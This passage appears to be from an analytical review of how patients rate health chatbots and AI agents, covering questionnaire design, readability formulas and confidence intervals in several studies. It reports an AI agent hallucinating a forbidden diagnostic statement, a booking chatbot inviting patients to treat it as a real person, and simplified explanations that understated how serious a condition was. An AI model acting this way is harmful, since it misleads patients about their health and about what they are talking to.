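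The later version has four statements and is for patients of palliative care clinics. Patients say how true it is that they felt heard and understood, that the provider and team put their best interests first, that the team saw them "as a person, not just someone with a medical problem", and that it understood what is important in their lives. Only "completely true" counts towards the score, which is the average of the results for the four statements. As Walling, Ast and colleagues (2023) describe in *Patient-Reported Quality Measures for Palliative Care*, they refined the wording through cognitive interviews, in which people explain how they understand a question, then ran a pilot and a national field test. The National Quality Forum, a US organisation that reviews measures of healthcare quality, endorsed the measure.

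The National Quality Forum's *Measure Worksheet* reports the field test in 44 palliative care programmes. Alpha was 0.90, and when patients answered again by phone within 48 hours, their two sets of answers correlated at 0.85. Scores correlated at 0.54 with a CAHPS communication score and at 0.48 with whether patients had received the help they wanted for pain. Programmes scored between 54 and 85 out of 100, so the measure can separate good programmes from weak ones if enough patients respond. The developers estimated that this takes 37 to 45 patients per programme, because only about 5% of the variation in answers was between programmes.

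These results support using the four statements to compare palliative care clinics, but using them to rate an AI raises new difficulties. The statements refer to "this provider and team", and the developers did not test how patients told team members apart. If a clinic adds a voice agent to its team and its score drops, nobody can tell from the score whether patients felt ignored by the agent or by a nurse. The timing also differs. In the version for Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, patients report on a visit within 60 days, according to *2026 Measure 495 MIPSCQM* (2026). Patients who rate an AI, as some have rated ED GOAL-AI on whether they felt heard, usually do so within minutes.

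### Feeling respected and being respected

Patients are the best authority on whether they felt respected, but they can't always tell whether the clinic and the makers of a chatbot did respect them, because some of what matters happens out of sight. If a chatbot passes a woman's account of her miscarriage to an advertising company, nothing in the conversation changes, and she may well give it a 5 for respect. Similarly, if a hospital's chatbot can't see patients' allergy records but lets them assume that it can, they may feel well looked after because nobody has told them about the limitation.

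The GMC questionnaire has an item on confidentiality, but the patient can only predict that the doctor "will keep information about me confidential", so the item in effect measures trust. The retest results fit this reading. Agreement between a patient's two answers ranged from 0.63 to 0.73 for the items on consulting skills, and from 0.58 to 0.63 for confidentiality and honesty. The gap is small and could have other causes, but people may well be less consistent about something they cannot observe.

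Patients can also feel disrespected when a chatbot has treated them properly. If a chatbot asks every patient about alcohol, a man may think it has singled him out and give it a low rating. His rating is useful because it suggests that the question needs an introduction, but it is not evidence of discrimination. Showing discrimination would require comparing how the chatbot treated many patients. Similarly, an auditor would have to see a company's data logs and contracts to establish whether it kept its privacy promises.

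### Pushy wording in a screening chatbot

Even when patients notice disrespect, a rating may not show what bothered them. Asa, an AI receptionist for a family doctors' practice in Islington, North London, uses WhatsApp to invite patients to cervical screening and book their appointments. For *Patient perceptions of rapport in a health appointment booking chatbot*, Dippold, Ghosh and Mold (2026) interviewed seven patients at the practice and surveyed 300 people eligible for screening through the National Health Service (NHS). They analysed the responses with a framework from linguistics that includes people's goals, their control over decisions and fairness.

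The University of Surrey, where the lead author works, summarises the findings in *Pushy NHS chatbots risk putting patients off screening appointments, researchers warn* (2026). Patients who liked Asa called it friendly, kind and "not forceful". Several found it easier to tell Asa than a male receptionist that they needed to cancel because of their period. But many found follow-up messages within 24 hours intrusive, and patients described "Let's book you in" as aggressive. Many became suspicious when Asa told them they could "chat to me as if I am a real person". The most consistent complaints were ethical ones about data security, impersonation and blurring the line between human and AI.

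A designer can learn from these comments which phrase to change and which reminder to delay. If the same patients had only rated Asa for respectfulness, someone who loved its tone but resented its reminders might have given it a 3, and so might someone with no strong opinion. A patient could also rate Asa "very good" for being polite and still feel pushed, because "Let's book you in" is polite by ordinary standards.

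Dippold and colleagues set out to study rapport, so their results can't show how often ratings would have missed these complaints, or whether the messages led anyone to skip screening. Seven interviews are also too few to show how common a view is among patients. Some of the interviewees may have been new to Asa, since researchers would ask anyone who hadn't used the virtual receptionist to try it, according to the University of Surrey's *Cervical screening participant information sheet* (2023).

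### Readability formulas

To measure clarity, researchers need a patient to rate it or take a comprehension test. A computer can calculate readability from the text alone.

A common measure of readability is the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The sentence "Do not take ibuprofen with warfarin" has 6 words and 11 syllables. Its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 0.39 × 6 + 11.8 × 11/6 − 15.59, or 8.4, so a 14-year-old should be able to read it. "You can take ibuprofen with warfarin" is dangerous advice, but it gets the same grade because it has the same number of words and syllables. The grade would also stay the same if the words were in random order. Most of the measured difficulty comes from the two drug names, and someone who takes warfarin every day is probably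 familiar with at least one of them.

The formula also does not measure the length of the whole text. In *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, Burns, Bice and colleagues put 100 questions from a telehealth website to ChatGPT and Gemini in May 2025 and compared the replies with those of physicians. The physicians' replies had an average grade of 9.2, ChatGPT's 9.9 and Gemini's 11.3, all well above the sixth-grade level that the American Medical Association recommends. The replies differed much more in length, averaging 194 words for physicians, 477 for ChatGPT and 889 for Gemini. For a patient with a migraine, Gemini's extra 700 words would probably matter more than the two-grade difference in reading level. Both chatbots ran on older models without special instructions, so a hospital's own system could well be briefer.

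### Patients who don't know they have misunderstood

A patient's opinion of clarity can reflect things that a readability formula misses, such as whether a drug name is familiar or the text is exhaustingly long. But people often think they have understood when they haven't. Engel, Heisler and colleagues measured this in *Patient comprehension of emergency department care and instructions* (2009). They interviewed 140 patients or caregivers after discharge from emergency departments in two American health systems. Participants rated their understanding of four topics: the diagnosis and its cause, the care they had received, the care they needed at home, and the reasons to come back. They also described each topic from memory, and two researchers compared these descriptions with the medical chart.

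Among participants, 78% fell short of complete agreement with the chart on at least one topic, and 51% did so on two or more. They reported difficulty understanding in only 20% of these cases. A clinic that relied on patients to report confusion would have missed about four in five of these gaps. Around a third of the gaps concerned care at home, where no nurse can correct a mistake.

Complete agreement with the chart is a strict standard, since some patients may have understood an instruction and then forgotten it, and some charts may record advice that nobody gave aloud. But *Patient Understanding of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2012) reported similar gaps among 159 patients whom Engel's group phoned a day or so after discharge. About 80% had incomplete knowledge of their home care and 79% of the reasons to return, but only 14% had incomplete knowledge of their diagnosis.

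Clinicians can check for such gaps with teach-back. After explaining something, the clinician asks the patient to say in their own words what they will do, corrects whatever is wrong or missing, and asks again until the patient has it right. Asking "Do you understand?" is a much weaker check because a patient who has misunderstood can sincerely answer yes.

In *The impact of teach-back on comprehension of discharge instructions and satisfaction* (2015), Griffey, Shin and colleagues randomly assigned emergency patients with limited health literacy (difficulty finding and using health information) to teach-back or ordinary discharge instructions. Patients in the teach-back group understood more about their medicines, self-care and follow-up. But they didn't rate their own understanding any higher, and they were no more satisfied on four CAHPS questions. Ratings alone would therefore have shown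 no benefit from teach-back.

A chatbot could use teach-back too, and the PACES rubric has an item on whether the doctor confirms the patient's understanding. Teach-back would show whether the patient had misunderstood the chatbot, but not whether the chatbot's information was correct.

An explanation can also seem clear because it leaves out the difficult parts. In national HCAHPS figures, hospitals had an average top-box score of 75% for explaining medicines but only 49% for side effects. Patients can evidently report an omission when asked about that subject, but a general question about clarity doesn't prompt them to think of side effects that nobody mentioned.

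### A study that measured clarity and comprehension

Patiently AI is an app that uses GPT-4o to rewrite medical notes for a chosen reader, such as an adult, a teenager or a carer. Lamb (2026), in *Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations*, recruited 54 adults through Prolific, an online research platform. Each saw five notes with the app's explanations. On average, they rated clarity 4.58 out of 5, and they answered 583 of 594 comprehension questions correctly (98.1%).

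These participants seem to have understood what they called clear, unlike many of Engel's patients. But almost everyone scored near the top on both measures, so the results can't show whether people who found an explanation less clear also understood it less. The test was also easy. Engel's patients had to describe their care from memory, while these participants answered multiple-choice or true-or-false questions about facts such as which drug the doctor had added. Someone who guesses on true-or-false questions will get about half of them right.

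Lamb did not measure how well participants understood the original notes alone. Participants might have scored almost as well without the app, or found some of the answers in the original notes, which they saw alongside the explanations. The study therefore has no measure of improvement to support Lamb's statement that "improved understanding" went with greater confidence in care. Participants preferred the app's version in 70% of their responses and the original in 21%, but this doesn't show that they understood the app's version better.

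Both the sample and the materials favoured the app. Two-thirds of participants had a university education, and 94% mainly spoke English at home. They were reading about invented patients, so the statement that they felt "more confident about my care" referred to care they weren't receiving. GPT-4o wrote both the notes and the explanations. Lamb, a medical writer, checked the notes for plausibility, but no practising clinician verified them independently. Real notes may contain private abbreviations, contradictions and gaps that are harder to explain. The study supports the conclusion that well-educated adults with time to read can pick out the main facts from these explanations, but it can't show how a frightened patient would manage with their own notes in an emergency department.

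Fifteen reviewers, including doctors, pharmacists and medical writers, also judged ten of the explanations. Their average clarity rating was 4.53, close to the participants' rating, but they flagged a possible safety concern in 19 of their 150 assessments. Nine of the ten explanations received at least one flag. The most common concern, in eight of the 19 cases, was that simplification made the condition seem less serious than it was. Simplifying an explanation in this way could raise its clarity rating while making it less safe.

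### Clear questions and clear explanations

A chatbot that takes a medical history mostly asks questions, while one that interprets laboratory results mostly gives explanations. When patients agree that a history-taking chatbot's questions were easy to understand, they aren't rating its explanations, and it may not have given any. A hospital can't use a high score for clear questions to justify letting the same chatbot explain a cancer diagnosis. The CAHPS and GMC items on clarity are about explanations, so a study of history-taking needs its own wording. A general item such as "The chatbot was clear" is a poor substitute because one patient may rate the questions and another the advice at the end.

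Explanations and questions also need different tests of comprehension. A patient has understood an explanation if they can restate it correctly or act on it, and a question if they took it as the chatbot's designers intended. Suppose a chatbot asks a man whether he takes any blood thinners. He knows warfarin only as his heart tablet, so he says no, and later he gives the chatbot a 5 for the clarity of its questions. A researcher could discover the mistake by checking his answer against his prescriptions. They could also ask him what he thought a blood thinner was, much as Walling and colleagues did when they tested the wording of their own questions.

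## Emergency department studies in which patients rated the AI

ED GOAL-AI, the voice agent that discusses goals of care, mostly asks questions and explains very little. Rahman, Cheriyan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of AI-Mediated Serious Illness Conversations*, tried it with 55 older patients in an emergency department. The patients rated its acceptability and respectfulness, the clarity of its questions and the ease of the conversation. Most ratings were very high, but the researchers had to stop one conversation because it had gone badly wrong.

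### The agent and its patients

Only 37% of seriously ill older adults report having had what clinicians call a serious illness conversation with a physician, according to research cited by Rahman and colleagues, and these conversations take place on average 33 days before death. Many of these patients visit an emergency department in their last months. The standard conversation guide often takes more than 20 minutes, but an emergency clinician has only about 16 minutes of direct contact with a patient.

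ED GOAL-AI aims to finish in about five minutes. It asks patients:

1. what a good day looks like for them
2. how they understand their medical problems
3. what matters most to them about their future medical care
4. whether they have told the people closest to them what care they would accept if they got sicker
5. what would be most important to them if time became short

The agent acknowledges each answer before moving on, and it can ask up to two follow-up questions if an answer is brief or unclear. One program transcribes the patient's speech, a language model writes a reply, and another program reads the reply aloud. The model is Qwen2.5 7B, a small model that the researchers ran locally because the conversations were so private. They trained it further on 500 synthetic conversations based on transcripts of real ones. They instructed it never to make statements about diagnosis, prognosis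 or treatment, and to refer medical questions to a clinician.

Patients aged 50 or over could join if they had heart failure, chronic lung or kidney disease, or metastatic cancer. Those with milder forms must also have had a hospital stay in the past year. Anyone aged 70 or over could join regardless of illness, and 35 of the 55 patients qualified this way. The published ratings combine both groups, so they come mostly from people who qualified by age rather than serious illness. The question about time becoming short may be much easier for a fairly healthy 72-year-old than for someone with metastatic cancer.

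Research staff brought a tablet to the bedside and stayed during the conversation, which may have influenced the answers. They could fix technical problems or stop the agent, but didn't prompt the patient. If a patient became distressed, a physician trained in serious illness conversations would step in. Patients filled in the survey after the conversation.

### Ratings and failures

Respectfulness scored highest, with 52 of 55 patients (94.5%) rating the agent "completely respectful". Ease of conversation scored lowest, with 36 patients (65.5%) giving it the top answer. Rahman and colleagues suggest that talking about the end of life is hard whatever the interface. They may be right, but the study can't separate the difficulty of the subject from the awkwardness of the agent, because no human asked a comparable group the same five questions. Such a comparison would be practical, since nurses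 also held these conversations through a tablet in an earlier trial by the same group.

Forty-nine patients (89.1%) finished the conversation, which lasted 4.5 minutes on average. Of the other six, one asked to stop and one had to stop for clinical care. Technical faults ended the other four conversations. The agent got stuck repeating questions in two, the audio failed in one, and in one the model hallucinated a diagnostic statement, which its instructions prohibited. In Northeastern Global News' *This AI voice assistant could help critically ill patients in end-of-life care* (2026), Smit Desai, one of the researchers, calls the response "not very nice".

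All four faults occurred in the first 23 conversations. The researchers traced them to the key-value cache, the memory a language model uses to keep track of a conversation. After they changed how the agent managed this memory, they saw no more technical failures in the remaining 32 conversations. The cache problem could explain the hallucination as well as the repeated questions, because the model received the rule against diagnosing in the same text as the conversation. But even when the memory works, a written instruction makes a forbidden statement less likely without ruling it out.

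Staff also noticed that in several early conversations, the agent said things like "I completely understand" when seriously ill patients became tearful. Clinicians learn to avoid this phrase and instead say something like "I can only imagine", which acknowledges the emotion without claiming to share the experience. Rahman and colleagues want to train future versions on more real conversations and on established ways of responding to emotion. This could improve the wording, but the language model worked from a transcript and couldn't hear a patient crying, so it depended on patients putting their distress into words.

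The paper does not report how the tearful patients rated the agent. Only three patients in the study did not choose the top answer for respect, so some of the tearful patients may well have rated the agent completely respectful. They may have forgiven the phrase or even found it kind.

Rahman and colleagues describe the diagnostic statement as a boundary violation rather than an ordinary performance error, and argue that even rare violations have outsized consequences in acute care. An average rating is a poor way to find them. If 54 patients give an agent 5 out of 5 and the one patient who heard a made-up diagnosis gives it 1, the mean is still 4.93.

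### Cut-offs and denominators

In the paper's summary figure, 46 of 55 patients (84%) found the agent acceptable. In the text, over 90% rated it "somewhat" or "completely" acceptable. That is at least 50 patients, so the two results must use different cut-offs. Most likely, 46 patients chose "completely acceptable" and at least four others chose "somewhat acceptable".

Northeastern Global News also gives the figure as 46 and says these patients found the conversations appropriate and were comfortable taking part. If 46 counts only the patients who gave the highest rating, at least four of the other nine also found the agent acceptable, though less strongly. A reader of the news report would naturally conclude that none of the nine did.

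The percentages are out of 55 although only 49 patients finished, so some patients apparently rated a conversation they hadn't completed. Fifty-two patients rated the agent "completely respectful", so at least three of them must have been among the six who didn't finish. Only two of those six stopped for reasons other than a technical fault, so at least one patient whose conversation ended because of a fault still rated the agent completely respectful.

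Including these patients is better than dropping them, because ratings from completed conversations alone would leave out people for whom the agent failed. But their ratings are hard to interpret. A patient who heard the same question repeatedly may have thought the agent polite but broken, or may have been rating the staff member who apologised for it.

The ratings also combine two versions of the agent, since 23 patients used it before the repair and 32 used it afterwards. Reporting the two groups separately would show whether patients found the repaired version easier to talk to, and a hospital considering the agent would only be interested in that version.

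### Confidence intervals for small samples

The common approximation for a confidence interval breaks down when a sample is small and nearly everyone gives the same answer. For 52 of 55 patients it runs from 88.5% to 100.5%, and a share above 100% is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the share, *n* is the number of patients and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The formula shifts the centre of the interval towards 50%, and by more when there are fewer patients.

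| Result | Patients | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Completely respectful" | 52 of 55 | 94.5% | 85% to 98% |
| Finished the conversation | 49 of 55 | 89.1% | 78% to 95% |
| Found it acceptable (probably top-box) | 46 of 55 | 83.6% | 72% to 91% |
| Top answer for ease | 36 of 55 | 65.5% | 52% to 77% |

Even at the lower end of the interval for respect, 85% of similar patients would give the top answer under the same conditions. The result for ease is much less certain, since the true share could be anywhere from about half to about three-quarters.

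One hallucination in 55 conversations is a rate of 1.8%, with an exact binomial 95% interval from about 0.05% to 9.7%. The exact method is a cautious choice for such a rare event. If the true rate were at the upper limit, the chance of one hallucination or none in 55 conversations would be only 2.5%, and if it were at the lower limit, the chance of any would be only 2.5%. If a hospital used the agent with 1,000 patients, the expected number of conversations with a hallucination would be between less than one and 97.

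The repair may have lowered the failure rate, but 32 conversations are too few to show that the problem is gone. Even with no failures in 32, the exact 95% confidence interval has an upper limit of 10.9%. The study therefore provides much better evidence that most patients find the agent respectful than that it seldom invents a diagnosis.

### Feeling heard by the AI and by doctors

Patients also rated how heard and understood they felt about what mattered in their care, once for their physicians and once for the agent. Rahman and colleagues describe the measure as validated by the National Quality Forum, but they cite the paper by Gramling's group on the earlier single-question version. The Forum endorsed the later version, which has four statements.

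Doctors scored 4.49 out of 5 on average and the agent 4.25. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.129), and the abstract calls the ratings "comparable". The *p*-value means that if patients felt equally heard by both, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 13% of the time. By convention, researchers treat a difference as significant only when this figure is below 5%. A higher figure doesn't show that there is no difference, because even an important difference will often be non-significant in a small study.

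A confidence interval shows how large the difference could be. Rahman and colleagues don't name their statistical test, but each patient rated both the doctors and the agent, so a paired *t*-test would be a natural choice. If they used one on all 55 patients, the interval follows from the published numbers:

- The difference between the means is 4.49 − 4.25 = 0.24.
- With 55 pairs, *p* = 0.129 corresponds to a *t* value of about 1.54.
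- The standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary from sample to sample, is 0.24 ÷ 1.54, or about 0.156.
- The 95% interval is 0.24 ± 2.005 × 0.156, or about −0.07 to 0.55.

The data are therefore compatible with patients rating the agent slightly higher than the doctors, and also with patients rating it more than half a point lower. A gap of 0.55 would appear if 55% of patients rated the agent one point below their doctors and the rest rated them equally.

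To show that the agent does about as well as doctors, the researchers would have needed to choose an equivalence margin, the largest difference they consider too small to matter, before seeing the data. With a margin of 0.3 points, the whole interval would have to lie between −0.3 and 0.3 to establish equivalence. The interval reaches 0.55, so it fails this test. The same data would have passed with a margin of 0.6, which is why a margin chosen afterwards proves very little. If the only concern is that the agent might be worse, researchers can test for non-inferiority, where only the upper limit matters. With a margin of 0.3, the agent would fail that test too.

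More patients would narrow the interval. The figures above imply that the difference between a patient's two ratings has a standard deviation of about 1.16. A study would need about 117 patients (((1.96 + 0.84) × 1.16 ÷ 0.3)²) for an 80% chance of demonstrating non-inferiority with a margin of 0.3, assuming patients truly feel equally heard by both. That is about twice as many as Rahman and colleagues recruited.

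The agent spent its whole conversation asking patients what mattered to them, while the doctors were treating an emergency and may never have raised the subject. Even a demonstration of equivalence would therefore show only that a conversation about values with the agent made patients feel about as heard as ordinary emergency care did. It would leave open whether the agent holds serious illness conversations as well as a doctor who has time for one.

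### Origin of the four acceptability questions

Rahman and colleagues measured acceptability, respectfulness, clarity and ease with one item each. They justify this choice as consistent with the group's earlier studies and report no validation of the items. In one of those studies, *Empower Seriously Ill Older Adults to Formulate Their Goals for Medical Care* (2019), Ouchi, George and colleagues developed a conversation for people, not a machine, to lead. They refined it in 16 mock encounters with clinicians and patient advisers, then tried it with 23 emergency patients and interviewed them afterwards. Seventeen patients (74%) assessed it positively.

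The 74% for the human version and the 84% for ED GOAL-AI don't show that patients prefer the AI version. The Wilson interval for the 74% (17 of 23) runs from 54% to 87%, so chance could easily account for the gap. The patients also differed. For the human version, Ouchi and colleagues recruited people aged 65 or over who had a serious illness or whose clinician would not have been surprised if they died within a year, and 43% had metastatic cancer, compared with 16% in the ED GOAL-AI study. The studies also measured different outcomes, one a positive assessment in an interview and the other the top answer on a five-point item.

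Reusing an item makes studies easier to compare, but it doesn't show that patients understand it as the researchers intend. Rodman and colleagues, by contrast, developed their questionnaire with patients and used cognitive interviews. Similar interviews about ED GOAL-AI could show whether a patient who ticks "completely acceptable" approves of a machine bringing up death or just didn't mind spending the five minutes. They could also show whether patients rating respectfulness have in mind the agent's words or the whole visit, including the staff member with the tablet.

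*Serious Illness Conversations in the Emergency Department for Older Adults* (2025) reports the group's later randomized trial of a nurse-led version with 141 patients. Patients who had the conversation did not report significantly more engagement in planning their future care, but clinicians later documented serious illness conversations in their records more often, a difference that the patients' self-reports alone would not have shown.

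### A chatbot that asks about social needs

Emergency patients had rated conversational systems before ED GOAL-AI. Between November 2020 and February 2021, researchers at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle tested HarborBot, a scripted chatbot that asks about needs such as housing, food and money and then lists local services. Patients read its questions on a tablet, with the option to listen to them, and tapped their answers. Staff approached 832 patients, 410 agreed to take part, and the analysis covers 350 who finished.

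At the end, the chatbot asked patients to rate one statement each on acceptability, appropriateness and feasibility, the three concepts that Weiner's scales measure. The acceptability statement was that they liked using the chatbot to answer these questions. Its mean rating was 3.93 out of 5, compared with 4.10 for appropriateness and 4.20 for feasibility, so patients evidently found the chatbot easy and suitable but liked it slightly less.

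Of the 297 patients who rated the acceptability statement, 87 (29%) completely agreed, 136 (46%) agreed, 53 (18%) were neutral and 21 (7%) disagreed. HarborBot's top-box score is 29%, compared with a probable 84% for ED GOAL-AI. HarborBot's patients were much younger, with a mean age of 41, and people may be more willing to call a conversation acceptable than to say they like answering questions about money. The gap shows that emergency patients don't automatically choose the top answer, but not which system is better.

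The researchers also interviewed 22 of the patients by phone. Many liked being able to tap their answers so that other people in the waiting area couldn't overhear. One was reluctant to admit to trouble with utility bills in case it affected their care. Few showed the printed list of their needs to a clinician. Privacy is a greater problem with ED GOAL-AI, because it plays questions about dying through a loudspeaker and patients have to answer aloud, yet none of its four survey items covers privacy.

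*Investigating Implicit Adaptivity for an LLM-based Companion for low-acuity Patients* (Klein, 2026) describes plans for an AI companion that would reassure and inform patients while they wait in a Berlin emergency department. In early interviews, some patients found typing cumbersome, and patients were uncomfortable speaking about their symptoms in an open waiting area. Clinical staff often imagined the AI as a first point of contact, but patients strongly valued meeting a human first, so Klein limits the companion to waiting times. The project is still at the design stage, and patients have not yet rated a working system.

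### A symptom-taking tool in Stuttgart

In August 2020, 81 patients at a Stuttgart emergency department tried an Ada Health tool that asks about symptoms on a tablet and sends a report to the doctor. The tool chooses its questions by calculating which conditions are probable and urgent, and patients answer yes or no to each question or skip it. Scheder-Bieschin, Blümke and colleagues asked patients, physicians and nurses whether they would recommend the tool (*Improving Emergency Department Patient-Physician Conversation Through an Artificial Intelligence Symptom-Taking Tool*, 2022).

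In the abstract, 78% of patients gave positive answers, and 53% of physician ratings and 76% of nurse ratings were positive. The nurse figure, given as 61 of 80 ratings, is a mistake, because nurses completed only ten questionnaires and all ten were positive. In the paper's main results table, 61 of 80 is the number of patients who needed little or no help with the tool. The correct figure for nurses is 100%, though ten voluntary questionnaires are weak evidence of what nurses thought.

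In the table, 60 of the 77 patients who answered would recommend the tool, while the abstract gives 63 of 81. Both come to 78%, but the abstract's figure includes four patients who skipped the question. Among physicians, 41 of 77 ratings (53%) were positive, but these ratings came from only 24 physicians, some of whom rated the tool for several patients, so the 53% is a share of ratings rather than of physicians. A confidence interval that treated the 77 ratings as independent would probably be too narrow, since a physician who likes the tool is likely to recommend it each time.

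Physicians were understandably less enthusiastic than patients. They found the report medically helpful in 55% of ratings and time-saving in 35%. Many patients had a problem that a doctor could recognise at a glance, so a long list of symptoms added little. Patients never saw the report, but they could judge whether the questions were clear, and 86% said they understood them.

Like the ED GOAL-AI team, Scheder-Bieschin and colleagues changed their tool partway through the study, but they reported results for each version, so readers can see what patients thought of the final one. With the first version, 78% of patients understood the questions, compared with 97% with the second. Different patients used each version, so the changes to the tool may not explain the whole rise.

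Three-quarters of the patients who answered (55 of 73) agreed that they felt better understood by the physician because the physician already knew about their problem. To answer, patients had to go beyond their own experience and imagine how the same consultation would have gone without the tool.

### A comparison with ordinary care in Berlin

In *Impact of a Symptom Checker App on Patient-Physician Interaction*, Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned patients with less urgent problems either to use Ada Health's app before seeing the doctor or to have ordinary care, a comparison that the Stuttgart patients could only imagine. The trial took place at two emergency departments and an urgent care practice in Berlin. After seeing the doctor, 363 patients rated their satisfaction with the consultation on a scale from 0 to 100.

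Satisfaction averaged 78.5 with the app and 80.8 without it. The app's estimated effect was −2.4 points (95% interval −6.3 to 1.1). Yet when asked directly, 66 of 164 app users (40%) said the app had improved the interaction, and only three said it had made it worse. Without the comparison group, these answers would have looked like good evidence that the app helped.

The researchers had decided in advance that a difference of 5 points would matter. The interval lies below +5, so the trial is good evidence against an improvement in satisfaction of that size. But the interval extends past −5, so the trial doesn't rule out a decline of 5 points or more. Five points on a 100-point scale is equivalent to 0.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. By that standard, the gap of 0.24 between ED GOAL-AI and the doctors would be large enough to matter.

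The trial has weaknesses. The app group was about five years younger on average, and more of its patients did not complete the final survey. Physicians had looked at the app's report for only about 60% of the app group, which could have reduced any benefit. But the researchers found no significant difference even when they counted only app users whose physician had read the report.

Schmieding and colleagues suggest that their questionnaire may have missed a real benefit, or that the app may help only some patients. Another possibility is that patients credited the app for consultations that would have gone just as well without it. Interviews in *Patient Perspectives on a Symptom Assessment App in Emergency Care* (Schorr, Schmieding and colleagues, November 2026) offer some support for the last explanation. Of 18 app users from the trial, 13 said the app had no influence on their interaction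 with the doctor, three said it had, and two were unsure. In 16 cases, neither the patient nor the doctor had mentioned the app during the consultation.

Seventeen of the 18 interviewed patients would consider using such an app again, although most had noticed no effect on their consultation. Some had found that it helped them think about and describe their symptoms, and others wanted help deciding whether to see a doctor at all. A company could truthfully advertise the patients' willingness to use the app again without mentioning that most saw no effect on their consultation. Schorr and colleagues note that Ada Health funded the Stuttgart study, whereas the German health ministry paid for the Berlin project.

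## Studies that record ratings, accuracy and safety together

Researchers can avoid using patients' ratings as a proxy for accuracy or safety by having a different observer measure each outcome, with a different instrument and at a different time. Brodeur and colleagues did this in their study of AMIE, Google's diagnostic chatbot, at a primary care practice in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients completed a text chat with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment, and 98 of them then saw a clinician.

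| Outcome | Observer | Instrument | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of the conversation | A physician watching by screen share | Four criteria for stopping the chat | During the chat |
| Patient experience | The patient | The GMC questionnaire and parts of two rubrics | After the chat and a talk with the supervising physician |
| Attitude towards AI | The patient | General Attitudes towards AI Scale | Before the chat, after it and after the appointment |
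| Usefulness to the clinician | The clinician who saw the patient | A short survey | After the appointment |
| Quality of the conversation | Three physicians reading the transcript | Two rubrics | Weeks later |
| Quality of diagnoses and plans | Three physicians who did not know which were AMIE's | Five-point ratings and direct comparisons | Weeks later |
| Diagnostic accuracy | Two physicians comparing AMIE's list with the final diagnosis | A five-point scale of closeness | Eight weeks after the appointment |

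AMIE starts with the patient's main complaint and chooses further questions based on its current list of possible diagnoses. It then summarises the patient's story, invites corrections and presents several possible diagnoses to discuss with the clinician. The clinician received the transcript and a summary before the appointment. AMIE also wrote a management plan covering tests, treatment and follow-up, but the researchers kept the plan from patients and clinicians and used it only for the later comparison. Patients' ratings of AMIE therefore can't reflect the plan.

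### No safety stops in 100 chats

The supervising physicians had instructions to stop a chat if they were concerned that someone would come to immediate harm, if the AI caused serious distress, if there was a potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to end the session. They stopped none of the 100 chats.

A count of zero doesn't mean that the risk is zero. If a share *p* of all such conversations would need a stop, the chance that 100 in a row need none is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. Even if one conversation in 100 needed a stop, this chance would be 37%, so a clean record would be unremarkable. The upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is the value of *p* at which the chance falls to 5%:

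(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 2.95%

The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. When researchers observe no events in *n* cases, the upper limit is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 100 chats, the limit is 3%. The exact interval used above for ED GOAL-AI would give 3.6%, since it allows for error in both directions rather than only upwards. With a 3% limit, a hospital that held 1,000 similar chats could expect anything from no stops to about 30. To lower the limit to one in 1,000, the researchers would have needed 3,000 chats without a stop.

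The 100 chats also came from two versions of AMIE. After 50 encounters, the team replaced the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses were slow, expecting only a minimal loss of performance. For the second version alone, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 6%.

These limits apply only to patients like those in the study. The researchers excluded patients who were pregnant, had a mental health complaint or needed emergency care. They also removed two people who started a chat but turned out to have a concern about pregnancy or mental health that differed from the recorded reason for their visit. A clinic that opened AMIE to everyone would have to handle more such patients. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't test whether AMIE would send the right patients to an emergency department, because no participant needed to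 go to one.

### Corrections that did not count as stops

On three occasions, a supervising physician spoke up without stopping the chat. In one, the physician ruled out an emergency by asking about symptoms. In another, the physician explained when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third, the physician corrected AMIE, which had told a patient that the date of a past operation was in the future.

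The Lancet has since published a peer-reviewed version of the study, which Google announced in October in Schaekermann's *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (2026). According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), supervising physicians corrected or added to as many as six chats and noted one made-up statement. Six of 98 is 6%, with a Wilson interval from 3% to 13%. These corrections and additions are consistent with no chats being stopped, because a physician can add a missing warning without thinking the chat must end.

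What counts as a stop is partly a matter of judgement. "Potential for clinical harm" is a broad criterion, and a more cautious supervisor might have applied it when AMIE left unclear when to seek emergency care. A physician was there to explain this, but without one the patient might have gone home not knowing which symptoms were urgent. A hospital that plans to run a chatbot unsupervised should therefore give more weight to the corrections than to the stops.

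Clinicians who saw the patients afterwards also rated whether preparing with AMIE was harmful. In the 44 surveys where they had read AMIE's transcript or summary, they called it harmless or somewhat harmless in 30, gave a neutral answer in 13 and called it somewhat harmful in one. The survey answer alone doesn't establish what that harm was, and it may have been to the clinician's preparation rather than to the patient. But the supervising physicians could not have recorded it, because their part ended before the appointment.

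Supervision can also happen after a message has reached the patient. With Mo, a chatbot from the French health company Alan, a physician has to rate each reply within 15 minutes. This requires less of a physician's attention than watching whole conversations, but a patient could act on a wrong reply before the rating arrives. A low number of interventions could therefore mean different things in studies of the two systems.

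Reporting guidelines, which list what researchers should disclose, can make such differences visible. Brodeur and colleagues followed TRIPOD-LLM, a guideline for research on language models in healthcare. DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline for early clinical trials of AI decision support, has separate items for safety and for human factors such as usability. Under the safety items, researchers should report how they defined and detected significant errors and how they identified harm to patients. CHART, from 2025, is for studies that assess health advice from chatbots. None of these guidelines sets a minimum level of safety or satisfaction, so a study can follow one fully even if it finds that the chatbot is unsafe.

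### How often AMIE listed the right diagnosis

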